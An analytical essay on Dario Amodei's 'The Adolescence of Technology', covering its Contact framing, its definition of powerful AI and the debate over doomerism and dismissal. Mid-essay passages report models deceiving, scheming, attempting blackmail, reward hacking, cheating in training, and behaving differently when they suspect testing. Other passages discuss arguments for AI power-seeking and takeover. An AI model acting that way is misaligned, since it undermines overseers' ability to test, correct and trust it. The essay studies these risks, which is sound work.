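# Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology": its framing and what it asks of governments and companies

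## The essay, its opening scene and what it means by powerful AI

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* is an essay of about 20,000 words on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and what companies and governments should do about them. Amodei published it on his own website on 26 January 2026. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which trains the Claude models. Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning one of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, and it also does a lot of research on making such systems safer. Amodei is therefore warning about a technology his own company builds, which matters for several of his arguments.

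The essay opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. An astronomer has detected the first radio signal from an alien civilisation, and an international panel is deciding whether to send her to meet the aliens. The panel asks what one question she would put to them, and she says she would ask how they evolved and how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei writes that he keeps thinking about this scene and wishes he had the aliens' answer. He believes humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" and is about to receive almost unimaginable power. He finds it deeply unclear whether its social and political systems are mature enough to handle that power.

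The essay has an older companion. In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, described what the world might look like if everything went right, under five heads: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He also explained there why he usually talks about risks instead. Market forces will deliver many of the benefits more or less unaided, he argued, whereas the risks depend on what people do, and an AI executive who dwells on the benefits can sound like a propagandist. In the 2026 essay he presents the earlier one as a picture of a civilisation that has reached adulthood, and turns to the passage that comes before. (Amodei went further in two later texts of 2026, calling in June for binding tests that can block a release and in September for slower capability gains. Neither position is in the January essay.)

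### Where "technological adolescence" comes from

The line is from the 1997 film, and Amodei correctly credits "the movie version". IMDb's *Contact (1997)* page has the exchange in nearly the same words. A panel member asks what the astronomer, Ellie Arroway, would say to "these Vegans", the senders of a signal from the star Vega. Sagan did not write the screenplay, which Turner Classic Movies credits to James V. Hart and Michael Goldenberg. He died in 1996, before the film was complete.

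It is unsettled whether the phrase also appears in the 1985 novel, but the idea certainly does. In a scene that a blog reproduces as *Excerpt from Contact by Carl Sagan* (2011), Arroway asks one of the aliens what he really thinks of humans. He says he is amazed that they haven't blown themselves "to bits by now", and that civilisations with only short-term perspectives "just aren't around" after a while. The quotation site Quotewise attributes a bleaker passage to Sagan that reads like part of the same conversation. In it, aggressive civilisations destroy themselves "almost always", and the proper thing is to leave them alone while they work out their destiny.

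Sagan had used the phrase years before either version of the story. Reality Sandwich's *Techno-Adolescence and Type I Civilizations* dates one use to *Smithsonian* magazine in 1978, and the same sentence appears in Sagan's article *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, as part of an argument for listening for signals from space. A society even slightly less advanced than ours has no radio astronomy and cannot send anything, so any sender is probably far ahead of us. Even before anyone decoded it, a signal would show that "it is possible to live through technological adolescence", because the sender has done so. Sagan also hoped that an early message might contain "detailed prescriptions for the avoidance of technological disaster", which is what Arroway asks about roughly two decades later. The disasters he listed were nuclear arsenals, population growth, poverty, shortages and damage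 to the environment.

Behind this argument stands the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961 as the agenda for a small conference on intelligent life elsewhere. It estimates N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy whose signals we could detect:

$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

The Center for Astrophysics' *Prospects for Life in the Galaxy* defines the factors. R is the rate at which stars form. The next factors are the fraction of stars with planets, the number of planets per system that could support life, and the fractions of those on which life arises, intelligence evolves and a technological society develops. L is the average lifetime of such a society, in years.

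The factors before L multiply to give the rate at which new technological civilisations appear. Suppose, for illustration, that one appears in the galaxy every ten years. If they last ten million years on average, there are 0.1 × 10,000,000 = one million at any time, which happens to be the number Sagan gave in his article. If they last only 200 years, with the same astronomy and biology, there are 20 among about 250 billion stars.

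L is also the factor people know least about. Seth Shostak (2009), in *The Value of "L" and the Cosmic Bottleneck*, notes that it depends on sociology and that published estimates of it differ by a factor of 100,000. He quotes Sagan's admission at a 1971 conference that estimates of L rest on "no examples at all". In Shostak's pessimistic case, every species invents nuclear weapons at about the time it invents radio, as humans did. It then becomes detectable just as it becomes able to destroy itself, and L may be a few centuries or less. Sagan called this dangerous early period "technological adolescence", and he had no data to support his hope about how it ends.

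### Who is growing up?

Although the title attributes adolescence to technology, Amodei mostly applies the metaphor to humanity. He writes that this passage will test "who we are as a species" and that our institutions may lack maturity. On this reading, AI is a power that humanity is gaining, perhaps before it is ready. But he also describes training an AI model as closer to growing something than to building it, and he worries about models that develop unstable or violent personalities, so the metaphor seems to fit AI as well.

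The two readings point to different remedies. If humanity is immature, the remedy is laws, institutions and restraint, but if the technology is immature, the remedy is research and engineering, which people at companies like Anthropic are best placed to do. Amodei wants both, and the ambiguity lets him move between them without comment.

Under either reading, the word "adolescence" is also too reassuring. A biological programme takes nearly all human adolescents to adulthood, but species and civilisations have no such programme. Evolution has no set course, and a civilisation that survives a dangerous century will not necessarily be wiser for it. Sagan's alien thinks that aggressive civilisations almost always destroy themselves rather than mature.

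### Power before maturity

"The Adolescence of Technology" opens by claiming that humanity gains power before it is mature enough to use it, that nobody can avoid this transition, and that humanity can survive it.

Taken alone, the claim about power is close to a truism, because people mostly learn to handle a technology by having it. Air traffic control came after aircraft, and the treaties on nuclear weapons came after the weapons. The gap between having a technology and knowing how to handle it is a special danger with AI only if the power grows faster than institutions can learn, or if the first large mistake leaves nobody able to learn from it. Amodei believes both, and the rest of his essay largely argues for them.

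Amodei's evidence that institutions are immature is mainly political. He complains that US policymakers have largely rejected even modest measures such as chip export controls and light regulation. He attributes this to money, and says AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation struggles to restrain it at all. His explanation has some merit, but the rejection is weak evidence of immaturity because he favours these measures. Someone who thinks they are mistaken could see rejecting them as good sense. A fairer test would be whether governments act on dangers they themselves acknowledge.

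### "Inevitable"

Amodei calls the passage inevitable in his first paragraph. He gives his reasons only near the end of the essay, where he argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and that there are too many rivals for anyone to stop. He is a little more careful there, writing that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable" from the invention of the transistor. He had already written in 2024 that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable", while the risks "are not predetermined".

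A reader who accepts the word "inevitable" has already accepted a policy conclusion. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the only questions left are how to build it and who should do so. That premise is convenient for the head of an AI company, though it may still be right. But "inevitable" can mean several things, and some are more plausible than others. It is hard to dispute that somebody will build powerful AI at some point in the coming centuries, even if its arrival can be delayed. The claim that it must arrive within a few years, from the present companies at their present pace, is much stronger, and most of the disagreement over AI policy is about what this claim adds to the weaker one.

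Amodei treats powerful AI as inevitable but rejects the idea that doom is, calling it "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Critics of the AI race can say much the same about the belief that the technology is inevitable, because a developer who is sure that others will build it anyway has a reason to go ahead, which then confirms its rivals' own fears. Amodei could reply that many independent parties have strong motives to build powerful AI, whereas nobody wants doom. That reply is only as strong as his argument that rivals cannot reach or enforce an agreement.

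At the end of his essay, Amodei imagines, "as Sagan did in *Contact*", the same story playing out on thousands of worlds, with each species passing through industry and nuclear weapons to its final test, machines that think. The closest match in Sagan's work is a passage in a later book, *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), which Stafforini reproduces in *self destruction*. In that passage, civilisations discover science and quickly create devices that can alter their world, and those that survive do so because they "place limits on what may and what must not be done". In *Contact*, going by a passage on Quotewise, the alien message reaches a world that is cautiously experimenting with giving up nuclear weapons. Sagan's civilisations thus survive partly by giving something up. Amodei also wants rules, but he holds that nobody will give up AI.

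### What survivors could tell us

Amodei says the risks can be overcome and that he would even call the odds good. Sagan's argument supports only the first claim. One surviving civilisation would prove that survival is possible, but the odds could still be nine in ten or one in a million.

In most human rites of passage, elders who have been through it themselves stand by to help, but humanity has no older civilization to ask. Dreier (2022), writing for the Planetary Society, describes Sagan's hope for a cosmos full of life that had "survived its adolescence" and wanted to help humanity do the same, but no signal from such life has come. In the film, Arroway meets an alien and has "so many questions", but she never gets her answer. He tells her that it has been done by "small moves" for billions of years.

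Suppose, though, that somebody could answer. Only survivors can, and this distorts what they would teach. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that reach the dangerous stage. Most race ahead with their new technology and a minority slow down, and slowing down doubles the chance of survival:

| Course taken | Civilisations | Chance of survival | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race ahead | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| Slow down | 200 | 10% | 20 |

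If an astronomer contacted all 60 survivors, 40 would tell her that they had raced ahead and come out fine. She might well conclude that racing is the way to survive, although it halved their chances. To correct her mistake, she would need evidence from the 940 civilisations that cannot reply. (The numbers are invented, and with other numbers the survivors' advice could be sound, but she could not tell which case she was in.) All 60 would also report that they had survived, but so would every survivor in a galaxy where 940 out of 1,000 came through. She could learn something about the odds from the number of signals she picked up, but much less from what the senders said about themselves.

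The same problem affects evidence from human history. Amodei ends by saying that humanity has a way of finding the strength it needs "seemingly at the last minute". Humanity has survived everything so far, including several decades with nuclear weapons, but any species able to review its own history will find that it has always survived, whether it was prudent or lucky. Survival alone is therefore weak evidence about the next crisis, though one can still learn from how particular crises ended and how close they came to ending differently.

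AI complicates Sagan's inference that a signal comes from a survivor, in a way that the dangers he had in mind did not. Nuclear war would leave nobody to transmit, but a civilisation that lost control of its machines might go on transmitting, with the machines running the equipment. The signal would still come from a survivor, but that survivor might be the machines rather than the species that built them.

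### The definition of powerful AI

Amodei avoids the usual term "artificial general intelligence", which he said in 2024 that he dislikes. His own term is "powerful AI", and Amodei repeats the definition from the earlier essay almost word for word, so that the hopes of 2024 and the fears of 2026 concern the same thing. He has in mind a model probably similar in form to today's large language models, with these properties:

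- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and produce difficult software from scratch.
- It has every means of working that a person has when working remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. With these it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, more skilfully than the most capable humans.
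- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and do them alone, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones for itself.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or slow software may hold them back.
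- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or all together, perhaps with some groups specially trained for certain jobs.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Intelligence, remote access, independence and the control of equipment describe one remarkable worker. Copying and speed turn that worker into a population, which sets the idea apart from earlier inventions. Once one system has been trained, a million copies can be available the same day, whereas each human scientist has to be trained separately.

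The definition doesn't cover consciousness or the system's aims. Leaving out the aims is useful because Amodei can later ask what happens if the system has bad aims, or none except its owner's.

The definition is also demanding, because a system must have all the properties at once. A model could prove new theorems and still be unable to run a laboratory for three weeks without supervision. But not all the risks require every property. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs one patient expert, and a million copies add little. Mass unemployment requires many copies that can work independently, but hardly a Nobel Prize winner's intelligence in every field. Some of the dangers could therefore arrive well before powerful AI does, and a single threshold tends to obscure that.

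In January 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI could be only one to two years away. His main reason was the "scaling laws", the observation that AI systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. He and his co-founders were among the first to document this pattern, which researchers have observed for about a decade, though he grants that it may not continue.

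### Fifty million geniuses

Amodei introduces the dangers with a thought experiment. He imagines that a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and it can take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. The reader is the national security adviser of a major state and has to report on the situation. Amodei expects that a competent adviser would call the situation something like "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

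Fifty million people thinking at ten times normal speed would do 500 million years of expert thinking in one calendar year. One million copies at the same speed would do 10 million years' worth, and 50 million copies at a hundred times human speed would do five billion. All of these fit "millions" of copies at "10 to 100 times" human speed, so the definition covers a 500-fold range of thinking power. How much of the thinking turns into weapons, medicines or money also depends on experiments, factories and legal systems, which move at their own pace.

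Alarm is the right response if the premise holds, but one can question whether AI would resemble a country. A country has a territory, a government and some common interest, whereas copies of an AI model run on machines owned by a company, in a state whose laws bind that company, and work for customers who want incompatible things. Several companies would probably have comparable systems at about the same time. The country in the story also appears suddenly, while real AI systems follow weaker ones, and people can find faults in those and prepare defences against them. Amodei mentions only one flaw in the analogy: the geniuses' motives could range more widely than human ones, from complete obedience to something quite alien.

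The comparison to a country understates the danger in one respect, though. Among fifty million people, some will disagree, leak, defect or go on strike, but fifty million copies of one model share the same training, so a flaw in one is likely to be a flaw in all of them.

The choice of adviser also affects the result. It is a security adviser's job to look for threats, and a health minister who received the same news would start with a list of diseases. Amodei can reply that he wrote the health minister's report in 2024. The security adviser's list has five entries, and they are the five categories of risk around which he builds the rest of the essay:

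1. Autonomy risks: the country has aims of its own, is hostile, and might dominate the world.
2. Misuse for destruction: the country follows orders, and terrorists or other rogue actors use it to cause far more damage than they could alone.
3. Misuse for seizing power: a dictator or a rogue company controls the country and uses it to dominate everyone else.
4. Economic disruption: the country trades peacefully, but is so productive that it causes mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth.
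5. Indirect effects: the country's inventions change the world so fast that the change itself is destabilising.

Amodei orders the dangers by supposing at each step that some earlier danger is gone and asking what would remain. This shows that an AI that reliably does as it is told would not necessarily be safe, though people often assume it would. The second and third dangers require such an AI, which Amodei calls "a country of mercenaries". Progress against the first danger can therefore make the next two more serious unless somebody also controls who gives the orders.

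## Why it rejects both doomerism and dismissal

Before detailing the five dangers, Amodei sets three rules for discussing them. People should avoid "doomerism", acknowledge how uncertain the subject is, and keep any intervention, above all by governments, as narrow as possible. With the first two rules, he rejects both the certainty that AI will destroy humanity and the belief that it poses no danger.

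Amodei briefly acknowledges that AI may advance much more slowly than he expects, that the risks he lists may never materialise, and that he may have missed others. He says nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", which is hard to square with the "very strong chance" he sees of powerful AI within a few years. He seems much more confident that powerful AI is coming than about what it will do. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, is more doubtful about the timing, giving powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. But he rejects the idea that the risks might never materialise. He argues that the dangers will be there if AI becomes advanced enough, and that the hope is that people deal with them.

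The rule against doomerism caused far more argument.

### A belief and a manner

Amodei uses "doomerism" to mean both the belief that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". When worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, he writes, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensationalist social media accounts. He says they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He grants that many other people have thought soberly about AI risk for years. In a footnote, he extends the criticism to optimists, saying that prophecies of salvation are as unhelpful as prophecies of doom.

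A person can calmly conclude that catastrophe is nearly certain, or shout about a risk they put at 2%. Because "doomerism" refers to both a high estimate of the risk and a hysterical manner, a reader who learns that doomers are hysterical will probably conclude that high estimates are hysterical too.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to this. He agrees with the essay's core message and credits Amodei with writing fairly clearly about the risks. But he puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over at around 40%, and considers that estimate reasonable even though some people who share it are sensationalists. He points out that Amodei would not want to be judged by everyone who thinks the risk is low, since some of them are sensationalists too. According to Greenblatt, some employees on Anthropic's own alignment science team think the risk is much higher than their chief executive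 does.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) distinguishes two groups that people call doomers. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.) The larger group puts the probability of human extinction from AI between 5% and 50% if progress continues, and Steven Byrnes loosely associates it with Anthropic's employees, among others. He belongs to a smaller group that expects catastrophe by default unless there is a technical breakthrough, and that considers a 50% chance of survival wildly optimistic. People in the larger group are called doomers even though none of them holds the belief that Amodei attacks.

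### Does anyone think doom is inevitable?

The organisation most closely associated with Byrnes's smaller group is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Harlan Stewart, who works on its communications, discussed the essay on Liron Shapira's podcast, in the episode *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. Speaking for himself, Stewart said his camp does not think doom is inevitable, and that if he thought so he would relax, because there would be nothing left to do. In response to the charge that that belief is self-fulfilling, he said it would be if it persuaded people to give up, but nobody he knows is telling them to.

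MIRI's conduct supports him. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Campaigning for a shutdown would make no sense if doom were inevitable.

Stewart does believe something close to what Amodei describes, though. He thinks disaster would be more than 90% likely if somebody built a superintelligence with today's techniques, and most of his optimism comes from the chance that nobody will. This is a claim about what happens if people go ahead. Warning them doesn't make the technology more dangerous, so the claim can't be self-fulfilling in the way a prediction of inevitable disaster can.

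The misunderstanding may come from Amodei's own premise that somebody will build powerful AI whatever anyone else does. Anyone who accepts both that premise and Stewart's figure has to conclude that doom is close to inevitable. Stewart avoids the conclusion by rejecting the premise.

| Who | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, in an interview | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
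| Greenblatt | about 40% | Misaligned AI takes over |
| Shapira | about 50% | Doom, broadly defined |
| Stewart | about 75% | Doom, broadly defined |
| Stewart | over 90% | Disaster, if somebody built superintelligence with current techniques |

These are personal judgements about different events, so one can't compare them closely. Amodei's 25% is not in the essay and covers more than AI takeover, so his figure for takeover alone is presumably lower. But it is hard to see at what probability sober analysis would turn into religion.

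### Who caused the backlash?

Amodei argues that sensational voices came to dominate the discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024 and made demands that the evidence did not support. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and turned AI risk into a polarised cultural issue on which politicians could not act. By 2025 and 2026, AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. He concludes that people should discuss risk soberly, so that their arguments still hold up when opinion shifts. He says Anthropic took the same cautious line whether or not worrying about AI was popular.

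Mowshowitz calls this story false. He thinks the backlash came mainly from a coordinated effort by economic and political interests, whose own language was far worse. He cites the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called AI the "Philosopher's Stone". He thinks the passage of time also contributed, because people took the fact that nobody had died yet as a sign that the warnings were overblown. He admits that worried people made mistakes, including the open letter calling for a pause in AI development and several proposed laws that would have applied to models trained with too little computing power to be dangerous. But he says every important political movement has overreached somewhere, and that most people in this one have been remarkably restrained. He also finds the religious comparison odd coming from the head of a company named Anthropic, in an essay that opens with *Contact*.

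Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz offers evidence that would settle the matter, such as a record of what changed particular politicians' minds. But Amodei's own text gives Mowshowitz some support. Amodei remarks in a footnote that the public, unlike policymakers, seems very concerned about AI. If sensational warnings had discredited the subject, they would presumably have put off ordinary people too. He also blames money, not anyone's tone, for the failure of even modest measures in the US. Both explanations could be true, since a lobby can use its opponents' worst spokesmen against them, but money seems to explain more.

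Stewart adds that calling worried people quasi-religious itself contributes to the backlash. That seems right, and it is awkward for Amodei, who wants politicians to take the same subject seriously.

One part of the complaint about manner has real substance, and it concerns what people demand rather than how they sound. A worldwide shutdown of frontier AI is an extreme measure by any standard, and it is fair to ask what evidence would justify it. (By September Amodei himself wanted slower capability gains.)

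### The argument that AI will seek power

The pessimists do have an argument, and Amodei sets it out before he attacks it. He says it goes back at least 20 years. Its usual name, which he doesn't use, is instrumental convergence, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a model to achieve many different goals in many different environments. It writes apps, proves theorems and designs drugs.
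2. A few strategies help with almost all of these goals, and one of them is to gain as much power as possible.
3. Because training rewards success, the model learns the general lesson. It comes either to want power for its own sake or to reason about every task in a way that leads it to seek power.
4. To the model the real world is just another task, so it seeks power there too, at the expense of humans.

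Amodei's reply is mostly about the third step. Whether a model learns that lesson depends on how it generalises from millions of training environments, a process he says has repeatedly proved mysterious. He thinks pessimists have mistaken a vague conceptual argument about incentives for a proof. He also thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often a clean-sounding story turns out to be wrong.

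He then points to what he considers a hidden assumption, that a model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and must pursue it in a "clean, consequentialist manner", choosing whatever action best achieves it. He thinks Anthropic's research suggests that models are messier than this. A model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, picking up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, which researchers call personas. Later training seems to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. It can also teach the model *how* to carry out a task, so the model won't necessarily reason its way to the conclusion that power would help.

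In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat and then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and afterwards behaved destructively in other ways too, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. When the researchers instead invited it to cheat, explaining that this would help them understand the environments, the other destructive behaviour stopped. This is much easier to explain if Claude is acting out a character than if it is pursuing one fixed goal. The result is not reassuring, though, because a small change in wording was enough to switch the character.

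Amodei keeps what he calls a more moderate and robust version of the worry. Models develop all sorts of strange behaviours for all sorts of reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as models take on longer tasks, and some of those will be destructive. He doesn't think anyone needs a particular story about how it happens, but he gives several:

- A model has read many stories about AIs that rebel, and comes to expect the same of itself.
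- It takes a moral idea to an extreme, and decides to exterminate humanity because humans eat animals.
- It concludes that life is a video game in which the aim is to defeat all the other players.
- It develops a personality that in a human would count as paranoid or violent.

Power-seeking could also arise this way, in a model that simply has a power-hungry character, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything they might achieve as one.

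The moderate worry also includes extinction, so Amodei differs from the pessimists over how likely that is. He denies that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". He may be right, but then first principles can't show that misalignment is improbable either. His reply gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 5% to Greenblatt's 40%.

### One goal or a hundred

Several critics accuse Amodei of attacking a strawman when he says the pessimists assume a single goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied using the example of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that wants only paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. In the reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky says the single goal only simplifies the explanation, and that a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would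 produce the same results.

Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a machine scores one point for each paperclip and two for each staple, and that either takes a gram of steel. Every gram is worth more as a staple, so the machine makes nothing but staples. Now suppose that extra items count for less and less, and that this happens a hundred times sooner for paperclips than for staples. With *p* paperclips and *s* staples, its score might be

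$$U = (1 - e^{-p/10}) + (1 - e^{-s/1000})$$

To maximise this, the machine divides the steel so that one more gram would add the same amount to either term, which gives *p* ≈ 46 + *s*/100. With a million grams, it makes about 10,000 paperclips and 990,000 staples. The second goal changes what the machine makes, but it still uses all the steel and leaves none for anyone else.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, nevertheless thinks the charge that Amodei attacked a strawman is false. The commenter argues that a maximiser with many simple goals ends up putting almost everything into one of them, which looks like monomania from outside and so supports Amodei's description. Amodei's mistake, according to the commenter, was to call this a hidden assumption when pessimists had argued for it carefully as a conclusion.

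The commenter has a point, and Yudkowsky's answer also addresses only half of Amodei's sentence. It shows that the number of goals doesn't matter if a machine maximises, but Amodei also doubts that models will maximise at all. People who want several things rarely maximise the total. They do enough of one thing, turn to another, and follow habits and rules they have never weighed up. If advanced AI is like that, the staples arithmetic doesn't apply to it.

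### Will capable models stay humanlike?

An AI that writes software might understand that seizing the world's computers would raise its chance of finishing a program, and still just write the program, because training has shaped it to write code and has given it no urge to maximise the probability that the code exists. People, too, often carry on as before after hearing a clever argument, even when they can't find the flaw in it. Several of Amodei's defenders are thinking of this kind of AI.

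Mowshowitz expects such habits to fade as models' limitations do, because he sees the psychological complexity of current models as a way of coping with those limitations. He also denies that an AI must be a maximiser to seek power. Power is useful for almost any purpose, and an AI that cared about virtue or followed moral rules could also conclude that it ought to have more power.

Byrnes makes the more careful case. He argues that an AI is astronomically unlikely to found a company or invent a new science by chance, so something must explain how it does. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. The AI may imitate humans, who already know how to do such things, or it may pursue certain outcomes by searching for actions that bring them about. He says today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and aren't ruthless because most humans aren't. But imitation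 can't take an AI far beyond what humans have already written down. Humans invented language, science and industry by pursuing goals, with no one to copy. Byrnes therefore expects developers either to find a way to make language models pursue goals in earnest or to replace them with something that does.

He thinks ruthlessness then follows by default, because a strong search finds every loophole. If people try to teach an AI that lying is bad by penalising it whenever they catch it lying, it learns to avoid getting caught.

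This is a better reply to Amodei than the strawman charge, because Byrnes accepts most of what Amodei says about present models but denies that it will last. But people also invent things by pursuing goals, and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to the social instincts that evolution gave humans, and says nobody knows how to build an equivalent. An optimist could answer that models have already absorbed something like those instincts from human writing, and might keep them while learning to invent. Byrnes's claim that models owe almost everything to imitation also becomes harder to defend as developers rely more on training by trial and error, though more of that training would increase the danger if Byrnes is right about it.

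Greenblatt has a related worry about speed. If AI takes over AI research, many years of progress might happen in one, and evidence about current models might then be a poor guide to their successors. He doubts that current methods would work on systems vastly more capable than humans, and he would put the risk of takeover at perhaps 20% even with Anthropic three months ahead of its rivals. Amodei expects AI to start building its own successors within a year or two, so he can't easily dismiss this worry. The persona research is good evidence that power-seeking isn't inevitable in models like today's Claude, but it is much weaker evidence about the models that Claude's successors design.

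### Who has to prove what

Stewart, quoted by Mowshowitz, accuses the AI industry of reversing the burden of proof. He argues that a company that may be about to build something catastrophic should show that it is safe, but AI companies demand definitive proof of disaster before they will change course. They dismiss arguments as "too theoretical" and accept only a narrow kind of empirical evidence. Because the future is always uncertain, he argues, this standard leaves no choice but to press on and see what happens.

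This objection is stronger than the others because it applies even if Amodei is right that the pessimists have no proof. An inconclusive argument can still justify serious concern, just as engineers can have good reason to keep a bridge closed without proof that it will fall down.

Amodei partly answers this when he discusses regulation. He is content for Anthropic to accept large costs for a risk that is merely credible, but he argues that a law is different because it forces costs on people who don't believe in the risk and may turn out to be right. It is a good principle that anyone who imposes a burden on unwilling people owes them evidence, but it applies to AI companies as much as to governments. Billions of people have never agreed to run the risks of powerful AI, which by Amodei's own account include extinction.

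These critics resent that Amodei describes a sensational way of talking about AI risk without naming anyone who talks that way, and so casts suspicion on a whole range of beliefs. None of them defends sensationalism. Amodei has good arguments against anyone who claims to be certain of doom, but few against those who merely think the risk is high.

### The case against dismissal

At the other extreme is the view that AI could never turn on people. Developers will train models to do what humans ask, so dangerous behaviour would have nowhere to come from, just as nobody worries that a Roomba vacuum cleaner will start murdering people. Amodei says in a footnote that this is not a strawman and that, as he understands it, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, holds this position. He doesn't quote LeCun, so the attribution is rather weakly supported. Still, he names someone who holds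 this view, which he never does with the doomers.

Amodei answers that the evidence already refutes this dismissal. Developers have seen models become obsessive, flatter users, deceive, scheme, attempt blackmail and cheat by hacking their software environments, though they wanted none of this. The comparison with a Roomba fails because AI models, unlike a Roomba, are trained on a vast amount of human writing.

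Amodei also responds to more careful sceptics. Some say that researchers entrap models by constructing artificial situations in which bad behaviour is the logical response. He replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only afterwards, and that Claude's "bad person" episode took place in real production environments. Others expect many AI systems to keep one another in check, as humans do. Amodei answers that AI companies use similar training techniques, so their systems may all fail in the same way, and that a few bad systems could do great harm wherever attack is easier than defence. Mowshowitz adds that the balance among humans depends on limits that AI lacks, such as being in only one place at a time and eventually dying.

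The remaining hope is that companies will catch problems by testing models before release. Amodei's evidence against this is stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested during some of Anthropic's tests. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it. Pre-release tests would therefore miss problems in a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

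By contrast, Amodei attributes no argument to US policymakers who deny that AI poses any risk. He says it would be "absurd to shrug" at a country of geniuses, and that many of these policymakers are doing so.

Amodei rejects both doomerism and dismissal fairly easily, but almost anyone could. "It must happen" and "it can't happen" both claim certainty, so one good counterexample can refute either. Nearly everyone who has thought about AI risk falls somewhere in between, with estimates from 1% to 90%, and they disagree enormously about what to do. Rejecting both extremes puts Amodei in that range, along with Greenblatt and Stewart, but doesn't show that his position within it is right.

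### Alarm and self-interest

Other critics think the essay is too alarming, or suspect the motives behind it. Quartz read it as a positioning statement in which Amodei asks society to restrain a race he helps to lead, and presents Anthropic as the one company that voices its worries. It observed that he describes the trillions of dollars at stake as a trap while "standing in it, collecting revenue". Quartz allowed that he might be sincere, but noted that Anthropic released an update to Claude on the same day.

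The computer scientist Ben Recht goes further in *The Reverent in the Right* (2026), written in November to mark Anthropic's stock-market flotation. He criticizes the company and its intellectual circle rather than the January essay in particular, and argues that we should read many of AI insiders' forecasts as design documents. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities a rogue AI would need to escape human control, including strategy, hacking, social manipulation and improving its own intelligence. Recht says Anthropic tells the public it is building a machine with exactly these abilities. On this view, the people most likely to make predictions of dangerous AI come true are those who repeat them while building it.

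Recht also stresses that critics were describing the same "silly stories" before large language models existed. The fears therefore did not come from studying such models, but they could still be right, since people can predict something before they have good evidence for it. Recht calls the coding agents amazing and concedes that none of the sceptics he recommends would have expected them to work so well.

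Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a different complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say they want to engage with people who claim their work will destroy the world, but that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the AI safety community. If they are right, Amodei had no definitive version of the pessimists' case to answer. Mowshowitz, however, points to a book-length statement of that case that Amodei could have addressed. Barnett and his co-authors also have a stake in the outcome, because they run an AI start-up.

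Amodei's middle position suits his company well. If the pessimists are right, Anthropic should stop building frontier models, and if the dismissers are right, nobody needs an AI company that specialises in safety. It makes sense for a careful company to build a dangerous technology only if the truth lies between these views. Self-interest can't show that Amodei is wrong, and some of what he asks for would cost Anthropic money. But it is a reason to look hardest at the points where his argument depends on the middle ground, such as the claim that nobody could stop AI development.

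### A different way to divide the debate

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the choice between Amodei and the pessimists. Kapoor and Narayanan had already objected to both utopian and dystopian visions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), because both treat AI as something like a separate species. In the newer piece, which announces a research organisation called STABL, the three plot how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the slowness of large organisations.

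They place many AI chief executives in the corner for people who take AI's power seriously but don't take the bottlenecks seriously enough. They call this view technological determinism and give the example of the prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years, linking to Amodei's 2024 essay. They put some of the industry's strongest critics in the same corner, because those critics also think AI's capabilities will decide everything and so concentrate on slowing those capabilities down. The opposite corner is for people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want to protect them from disruption.

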